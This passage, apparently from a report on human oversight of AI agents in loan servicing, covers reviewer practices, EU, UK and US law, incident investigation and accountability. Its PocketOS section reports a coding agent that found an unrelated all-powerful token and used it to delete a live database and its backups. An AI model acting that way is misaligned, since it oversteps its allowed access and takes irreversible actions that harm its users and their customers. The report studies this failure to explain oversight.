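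Review time, which the lender already records, is only a rough measure of how carefully an officer checks a file. In the coding study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code. An officer can also leave a file open without reading it, so a long review isn't necessarily a careful one. A sudden fall in review time is still a reason to look more closely.

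Finally, officers need regular practice without the agent, which Mitchell and colleagues propose as a way to preserve expertise. The coding study makes this plausible because it found a link between programming skill and detection, but it doesn't show that practice sessions would keep people skilled. The lender could give each officer a few complete requests a week, both ordinary and unusual, with no output from the agent. New officers should do more of these before they review anything, because they are still learning the skill.

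## What the law requires of human oversight

The lender could adopt all these practices simply to make fewer mistakes. In some places it also has a legal duty to involve people in an agent's decisions, or soon will. This is the position in December 2026:

| Rule | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
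| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts important decisions made solely by machine | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Allows most such decisions, with safeguards | In force since February 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Gives people a human review after an adverse decision | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Give people an opt-out or a human appeal | Start on 1 January 2027 |
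| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Advises organisations on overseeing agents | Voluntary |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight duties for high-risk uses of AI between the deployer and the developer, which it calls the provider. A lender that builds its own agent on a rented model and runs it under its own name would probably count as both.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse the output, stop the system in a safe state, and "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 therefore doesn't require a person to approve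 every action. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who isn't allowed to overturn a refusal lacks authority. One who gets thirty seconds per case arguably lacks support, although the Article sets no minimum time. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign competent overseers.

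### Which uses count as high-risk

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses. It includes certain uses in education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that decides who receives public benefits. A system can be high-risk even if a person has the last word. The European Commission puts software that matches candidates to vacancies in this class because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

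Assessing a person's creditworthiness is also on the list, but the lender's agent is a borderline case. An agent is probably assessing creditworthiness if it estimates whether a borrower will be able to resume payments, but may not be if it only counts earlier deferrals. The Commission has drafted guidelines on such questions, and McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) reports that the comment period ran until 23 June 2026.

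A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, notes that the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the exception leaves a gap. It can apply to certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review. But people may follow such a system's suggestions anyway, and once the provider has classed it as low-risk, Article 14 no longer requires anyone to guard against that.

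### The postponement

The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

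Some systems will remain outside the rules even then. If a system is on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that launched its agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid Article 14 for years. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change, but it probably should, because a new model may fail on different requests and stop to ask for help less often.

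Two other changes in the European Union's amendment affect the lender sooner. Providers and deployers must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The amendment also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The lender would therefore have to consider matched-profile tests with invented borrowers first. It would have a better case for using real data to compare error rates in past decisions, because invented profiles can't reveal those rates.

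### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

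Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 by having an officer approve refusals in bulk. Human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the test in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA assessed her creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency could have denied making a decision, while the lender might have been unable to explain the score.

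Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. They argue that the AI Act regulates how organisations design and staff oversight, whereas the Court looked at what actually determined the outcome. Their argument is persuasive, although the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, because a loan officer can rely just as heavily on an agent in the same office. The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much.

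The lender's decisions on the 9,275 monthly requests that no officer sees are clearly automated, and many of the refusals could significantly affect borrowers. Whether the other 725 are automated depends on what the officers do. If an officer reads the file and records a decision before seeing the agent's, the human review is real. If the officer sees the agent's decision first, planted errors test the review better than the officers' approval rate does. If officers approve most of the planted wrong decisions, the agent is determining the outcome.

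Stricter conditions apply when an automated decision relies on sensitive data, including health data. This could affect many unusual requests, because borrowers who ask for a deferral often mention an illness. The lender could send those requests to an officer, which it may want to do anyway.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them when the AI amendment took effect in July.

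### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about it.

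The UK test resembles the EU's, but failing it has milder consequences. A British lender can let an agent decide most deferral requests without showing that this is necessary for a contract or getting explicit consent. It must tell borrowers about the decision and let them make representations, contest the result and get a person to intervene. The older restrictions still apply to sensitive data. The UK safeguards therefore depend mainly on borrowers noticing and challenging wrong decisions.

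### Colorado and California

Colorado has the most detailed definition of human review. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output" and must have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. A loan officer who read only the agent's summary of a file would probably not meet these requirements.

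However, people get this review only if they ask for it after an adverse decision, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the person's rights, and a borrower could miss a payment in that time. The law covers lending and appears to include decisions about existing loans, since it mentions the "servicing" of credit. It exempts systems that only summarise information for a human reviewer without scoring or recommending anything. This exemption is risky in unusual cases, where a summary can mislead an officer by omitting one fact.

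Colorado's new AI law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law. The state's attorney general published an interim draft of detailed rules on 6 October and must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027.

Businesses and privacy advocates both object to how Colorado plans to enforce the law. The attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replies in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve more months. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*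 that many industries are exempt and individuals can't sue.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules apply only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If an officer meets this test, California's rules don't apply to the decision, but Colorado's law still would if the agent's output affected the result.

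Where California's rules apply, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules make an exception for some systems that only assess how well applicants would perform, provided the systems work and don't discriminate unlawfully. California's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by the main federal law on financial privacy. The lender's loan files may therefore be largely exempt from these rules, even if an agent it uses for hiring is not.

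### Do these rules suit agents?

The binding rules mostly apply to a decision or an output, but an agent reaches its decision in several steps. Suppose the lender's agent searches for earlier deferrals, counts one that the bank recorded by mistake, refuses the request, and sends a letter. The error happened during the search, but the rules apply mainly to the refusal. An officer can review the refusal carefully and still miss the error if the screen shows only the agent's count.

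The SCHUFA ruling may help here because the Court focused on an earlier automated result that had largely determined the final decision. By analogy, a court could treat the agent's count of earlier deferrals as the decision that matters, and ask whether anyone checked it. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence supports the same approach, because the officer would have to open the deferral records.

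Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a system that only produces a score. If an officer halts the lender's agent after it changes the payment schedule but before it sends the letter, the borrower won't know about the new dates. To reach the "safe state" in Article 14, the agent would have to finish or undo the work in progress. The drafters did not have agents particularly in mind, and a provider could easily read the Article as requiring only a stop button.

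The AI Act requires oversight to match a system's autonomy and risks, so a deployer can require human approval for rare, irreversible actions and monitor the rest. This makes the speed of agents less of a problem than it first appears. But the Act gives little guidance on choosing between these methods. The July amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but the list doesn't change what overseers must be able to do.

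Singapore's framework is more specific because IMDA wrote it for agents. It advises organisations to require human approval at checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, or when an agent behaves unusually. It also says that approval requests should be easy to understand, that reviewers should learn how agents commonly fail, and that organisations should regularly audit whether the oversight works. These recommendations are voluntary, but they fit the evidence on reviewers better than the binding rules do.

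### The dispute over relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that these policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 of them, and the evidence suggested that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing the algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal.

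The programmers and professional testers in the newer experiments missed most problems, which partly supports the first point. But the law students with a well-designed assistant did well, so the claim that people can't oversee AI is too strong. These mixed results strengthen Green's demand for evidence, since a regulator can't tell from an office's rules whether its reviewers will perform like the testers or the students.

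Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the AI Act for requiring providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, when deployers control causes such as workload, fatigue and time pressure. Providers may respond by just putting a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law requires more, because Article 14 says oversight must be effective, and they would read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26.

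They also doubt that regulators could easily enforce the duty, because a single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, and often nobody knows for certain what the right decision was. They expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who might look for signs of inattention in the timing of reviewers' decisions. They suggest that testing a particular arrangement directly could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to balk at the cost.

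This may take less work than they fear, at least for routine decisions. Planting errors for a year would take a few hours a month and give the lender 360 cases with known right answers. Those cases would be much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion about timestamps.

The laws may also push reviewers to overturn too many correct decisions. The AI Act warns about relying too much on a system but has no matching warning about overturning correct decisions, and Colorado tells reviewers not to default to the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will encourage overcorrection as a result. If the lender's officers tried to show their independence by overturning 5% of the correct decisions in their queue instead of 2%, they would add 34 errors a month and, at a detection rate of 60%, remove only 25.

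There is still a good case for keeping the duty of human oversight. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A right to reach a person also lets a borrower supply a fact that no test of the agent would reveal. Reviewers are expensive, so without a legal duty a manager who wants to save money may cut their time or authority first.

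The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar position in its 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions. It criticises overly optimistic assumptions about what human overseers can do, but recommends making oversight effective rather than abandoning it. Current law is weak because a deployer can often comply just by assigning a person to oversee the system. Requiring deployers to measure how many errors that person catches would answer much of Green's criticism.

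### What an auditor could ask to see

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A written account of the agent's known limits, and a demonstration in which an officer stops it partway through a task and reverses a decision |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The overseers' training records, their power to overturn decisions, and the time they have for each case |
| GDPR, Article 22 | What officers read before deciding, how many planted errors they catch, and the legal ground for decisions that no officer reviews |
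| UK Act | Why the lender considers each human step meaningful, and how borrowers can reach a person when there is none |
| Colorado | What evidence reviewers consulted, how often they changed the decision, and why the lender turned down any request for review as commercially unreasonable |
| California | How reviewers meet each part of the test for human involvement, or how people can opt out or appeal |
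| Singapore's framework | The list of checkpoints, the reasons for choosing them, and the latest audit of whether reviewers catch errors |

An auditor would start by asking why the lender thinks each rule does or doesn't apply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that few teams have a written, approved reason for how they classified a system. When asked about oversight, many point to an organisational chart, which names the person responsible but doesn't show whether that person has ever caught a mistake.

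The auditor could then sit with an officer and watch a few reviews. If the officer opens the deferral records and can explain what would have changed the decision, the review is probably real. The auditor could also follow one overturned refusal through to the payment schedule, to check that the officer's correction reached the borrower's account.

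## Investigating a failure and deciding who answers for it

Even if its officers notice 60% of the errors in the detector's queue, the lender makes about 131 wrong decisions a month. Suppose a borrower affected by one of them complains. The agent refused her a deferral because her file showed two earlier ones that year, and she says the bank recorded the second by mistake. The lender has to find out what happened, correct her account and look for other borrowers with the same problem, and somebody has to pay for the harm.

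### Stopping the agent and saving the evidence

The lender should first prevent more wrong refusals. Holding back refusals that rely on earlier deferrals, and treating the affected payments as deferred in the meantime, would probably be enough. The lender doesn't have to switch the agent off, which would leave staff with 1,000 hours of work a month. If an agent is deleting records, though, the lender should stop it completely and cancel its access credentials, because another process could still use them.

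Before anyone fixes anything, an engineer should copy the agent's instructions and settings, the policy text, and the borrower's records as they stood when the agent decided. The records are easy to forget, but if an officer removes the mistaken deferral from them first, the agent will get the request right on a rerun and the lender will learn nothing from the rerun. The reruns should also be done soon, because the lender rents its model and the developer may retire that version.

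### What the logs should contain

| Log entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions and policy, and settings such as temperature | Whether a rerun tests the same agent |
| The borrower's messages and every record the agent read | Which facts it had |
| Each tool call and its full result, including errors and empty results | Where a wrong fact came in |
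| The credential behind each call | Whether the agent had more access than the task needed |
| The decision, the agent's stated confidence and the detector's result | Why the case did or didn't reach an officer |
| What the officer opened, decided and changed, with times | Whether anyone really reviewed it |
| Every change to the lender's systems, with the old value | What the lender has to undo |

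The agent's own explanation can go in the log too, but an investigator should check it against the other entries.

The EU's AI Act requires less detail than this. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. A lender could therefore argue that it complies even if its logs omit the results of the agent's searches, although many errors would then be impossible to trace.

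Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Six months may be too short for loans. A borrower the agent refused in January might discover a missed payment on her credit record only in September, when she applies for a mortgage. The lender should keep what an investigation would need for as long as she could bring a claim, and delete other personal details.

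### Chance, a faulty rule or her name

The engineer next runs the borrower's request 20 times in the test copy of the lender's systems. If the agent refuses every time, the error is almost certainly systematic, because 20 refusals in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if the true failure rate were below 86%. If the agent refuses three times, the borrower was mostly unlucky, and the true failure rate is probably between 3% and 38%.

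If the agent never refuses in the test, the error may be rare, or the test may differ from the original run. For example, the original search might have returned a duplicate record. The engineer can check this by giving the agent the logged search results instead of letting it search again.

When an error is systematic, an engineer can find the step that causes it by correcting one fact at a time. If the agent grants the deferral once the engineer supplies the correct number of earlier deferrals, it had been counting them wrong. If it still refuses, it is probably misreading the policy.

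Suppose the borrower has a foreign-sounding name and asks whether that played a part. The engineer runs the request 100 times under five names like hers and 100 times under five English names. The agent refuses 30 times with the foreign-sounding names and 15 times with the English ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. If 30% and 15% are the true rates, the name made the difference in at least half of the refusals under foreign-sounding names:

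(0.30 − 0.15) / 0.30 = 0.5

The lender can't be more certain than this about her case, because nobody can observe what the agent would have done in that one run under another name. Many civil claims depend on whether something was more likely than not the cause, and with a figure this close to one half, the answer is easy to dispute.

### Finding the other borrowers

A systematic error is easier to trace through old decisions than an unpredictable one. Ordinary software can search the past year's 120,000 requests for refusals that counted a deferral the borrower hadn't asked for. If it found 240, officers could reread them all in 24 hours of work, at six minutes each.

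Random errors have no common feature to search for, but rerunning old requests can find them. Suppose all the errors on the year's 3,600 unusual requests were random, with a 15% chance of error on each run. If the lender reran every request five times and selected those where the original decision differed from most of the reruns, it would find about 607 requests, including 526 of the 540 wrong decisions. Officers could reread all the selected requests in 61 hours. If the agent had misread a clause instead, this method would miss the errors, because the reruns would repeat the mistake.

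Bias is harder to undo. If the agent refuses people with foreign-sounding names more often, neither method shows which of them it would have granted a deferral under another name. The lender could have officers reconsider every refusal in an unusual case with the names hidden, which would also avoid having to guess borrowers' ethnicity from their names. If the agent refused three in ten of the 3,600 unusual cases, the officers would need 108 hours to reconsider all 1,080 refusals.

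### Correcting the decisions and hearing appeals

For each wrong refusal, the lender restores the payment schedule, refunds the fees and asks the credit bureau to correct its report. That may not cover the whole loss, because a borrower who took out an expensive short-term loan to make the payment has also paid interest on it. When the lender has granted a deferral in error, it should usually let the deferral stand and correct only future decisions, since the borrower has probably spent the money by now.

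The lender should write to everyone affected, including borrowers who never complained, and explain what went wrong with their request, what it has changed and how to claim for other losses. The letter should also give the name and phone number of someone who can reopen the case. Any appeal should go to an officer who didn't approve the refusal, and that officer should start from the borrower's evidence rather than the agent's summary.

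The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system listed in Annex III contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. By that standard, "you have reached the limit on deferrals" is a poor explanation. The borrower needs the dates of the two deferrals the agent counted so that she can see that one of them is wrong.

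### Reporting to the authorities

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

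A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities and any importer or distributor. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties.

Most wrong refusals wouldn't count as serious incidents. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under the AI Act, financial firms have to report only the last of these. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. Whether the lender has to report anything may therefore depend on the result of the engineer's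 test with different names.

After reporting a failure, the provider must investigate it, but must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Rewriting the agent's instructions without telling them first could break this rule. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes that these can include a recall.

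According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, including the reporting duty in Article 73. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to lending until December 2027, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect on the lender before then.

### PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent came from the coding-software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system, when it encountered a credential that didn't match.

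The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation on Railway. The agent then used one command to delete the volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments.

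The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The following morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway did have another copy. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell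 Crane whether recovery was possible, perhaps because the people answering Crane didn't know about the offsite backups.

Four organisations could have prevented the loss or made it smaller:

| Party | What it controlled | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | The task, the project's rules, where it stored the token and whether it kept its own backups | It followed the vendors' advice and didn't know the token could delete data |
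| Cursor, the agent's maker | The agent's built-in instructions, approval prompts and automatic blocks | ABC News asked for comment and printed no reply |
| Anthropic, the model's developer | The model's training, including how readily it stops to ask | ABC News asked for comment and printed no reply |
| Railway, the hosting company | What a token can do, how deletion works and where backups are | A "rogue customer AI" with full access used an old route that lacked a delay |

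Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, so each was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and environment, but conceded that the sign-up process didn't make clear which to choose. Crane's complaint is partly right, because none of the token types Abdelwahab lists for an ordinary script is limited to a single operation, such as managing domains. Still, a project token limited to the staging environment would have been much safer.

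Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted the data at once. Railway has since added the delay to that route too. With the delay, recovery would have taken a few minutes instead of a weekend, and the change protects every customer, whichever agent they use.

Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. He argues, correctly, that instructions to a model are only advice, so the real limits have to be in the token system and the software that carries out deletions. But he doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands. If he had turned those prompts off, PocketOS contributed more to the failure than his post suggests.

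The "confession" in Crane's title is weak evidence. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. The record of commands can confirm the deletion but not the guess, for which the only evidence is the agent's own account.

A better investigation would rebuild the staging environment with a harmless token and a dummy volume, then run the task 50 times. If the agent deleted the volume in 40 runs, Cursor and Anthropic would have a repeatable fault to fix. If it deleted the volume only once, similar accidents would be hard to find by testing, and limits on tokens and deletion would matter even more. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports such a test.

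### Is there a responsibility gap?

When four parties are involved and none of them ordered the action, it can seem that no one was responsible. The best-known version of this idea is in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour well enough. The makers of a machine that learns can't predict everything it will do, and its users can't fully control it, so nobody meets these conditions for some of its actions. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

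Matthias had in mind machines that change their own rules while in use. The lender's agent doesn't learn from one request to the next, but nobody can predict its individual errors, so the argument still partly applies.

One reply is that someone can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting exactly how things will go wrong. The lender can't know which borrowers its agent will wrongly refuse next month, but it knows from testing that the agent gets about 45 unusual requests wrong each month, and it chose to use the agent anyway. To support their objection to the word "autonomous", Medsker and Virmani distinguish two meanings. Engineers use it for a system that works without instructions at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can give itself moral rules. Current agents are autonomous only in the engineers' sense, so calling an agent autonomous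 doesn't shift responsibility to it.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising someone's character and imposing sanctions, and that these are flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take a middle position in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They distinguish gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain themselves to each other, in public accountability, and in people's readiness to take on duties before harm occurs, and closing one of these gaps doesn't close the others.

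Their distinction makes the lender's dispute easier to settle. If everyone tested carefully and the agent still made a mistake too rare for any reasonable test to find, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the refusal. But the lender can still explain it, correct it and refund the fee, and it would be unfair to leave the borrower with the cost because everyone else had been careful. Matthias may be right about blame in a few cases like this, but he gives no reason to leave the other duties unassigned.

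IBM's Francesca Rossi, quoted by Aquino, says that only humans can be accountable for what AI produces, but this doesn't identify which person should answer for a failure. James Cook, also of IBM, describes an HR agent that explains parental leave, works out whether an employee is eligible and files the request. He says the company needs to have decided, before the agent makes a mistake, whether HR, IT, compliance or the process owner is responsible.

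### The moral crumple zone

After a failure, people sometimes blame the nearest human operator too quickly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although automated systems had shaped what the operators could see and do.

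The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 partly fits the pattern. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she was not blameless. But US accident investigators criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that such a job encourages.

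Loan officers who approve an agent's refusals could easily end up in the same position. If four officers share the queue of 725 cases, each sees about ten of the agent's errors a month. If they catch 60% of them, each officer misses about four a month, or 49 a year. A lender that treated every missed error as misconduct would be accusing each officer almost once a week, even though errors missed that regularly mostly result from how the lender arranged the work.

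### Meaningful human control in six minutes

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a way to tell real control from a name on a form. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which mainly discusses weapons and self-driving cars, they set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
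- **Tracing.** At least one person in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

At the lender, tracking means that a good reason to grant a deferral, such as the bank's mistake, changes the decision. The lender can measure this by planting wrong refusals in the officers' queue. If officers correct 60% of them, the agent and the officers together respond to such reasons about six times in ten. Giving officers the power to overturn refusals doesn't satisfy the condition if they rarely find out when to use it.

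The manager who approved the agent meets the tracing condition better than the officer does, provided the lender has made clear that the manager will answer for the results. The officer understands the file in front of her but may never have seen the agent's test results. The manager chose the six-minute limit, can change it, and knows that the agent gets 15% of unusual requests wrong. If checking who recorded a deferral takes ten minutes, the manager has in effect decided that officers won't check most deferrals.

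The officer still has some responsibility. She should open the deferral records when the checklist calls for it, and she should ask for more time when a file doesn't make sense. An officer who approves forty cases without reading them is at fault whatever the time limit. But if an officer does what she can in six minutes and misses an error that takes ten to find, the lender should change the limit instead of disciplining her. It also has to let officers take longer without penalty, or it can't expect them to ask for more time.

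### Courts and statutes

Courts and legislatures have mostly rejected the idea that an AI system can be held responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had bought tickets after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, noting that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal also held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another, and it ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

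The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives wrong advice is a simpler case than an agent that acts. Still, the reasoning applies easily to the lender, because a borrower who gets a refusal letter has no reason to care whether an employee or an agent wrote it.

California has a similar rule in Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute that its conduct caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else shares the fault. The law doesn't divide liability among those involved. If a car-rental firm sued in California over the PocketOS deletion, the rule would apply to PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic. It might not apply to Railway, which hosted the data but neither built nor used the agent.

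*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the maker of a system can be liable for discrimination when its customers make the final decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. None hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He argues that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

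In July 2024, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed much of the case to continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf, if they had delegated rejecting candidates to its software. She saw no legal reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to a person. In May 2025, she let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. But if the theory holds, a developer can't avoid discrimination law just because the employer officially made the choice.

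The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member state has to implement in its own law, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component, which could include a model inside an agent, can be liable alongside the manufacturer.

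Proving a defect in an AI system is hard, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and requires the court to presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A manufacturer is therefore better off with good logs.

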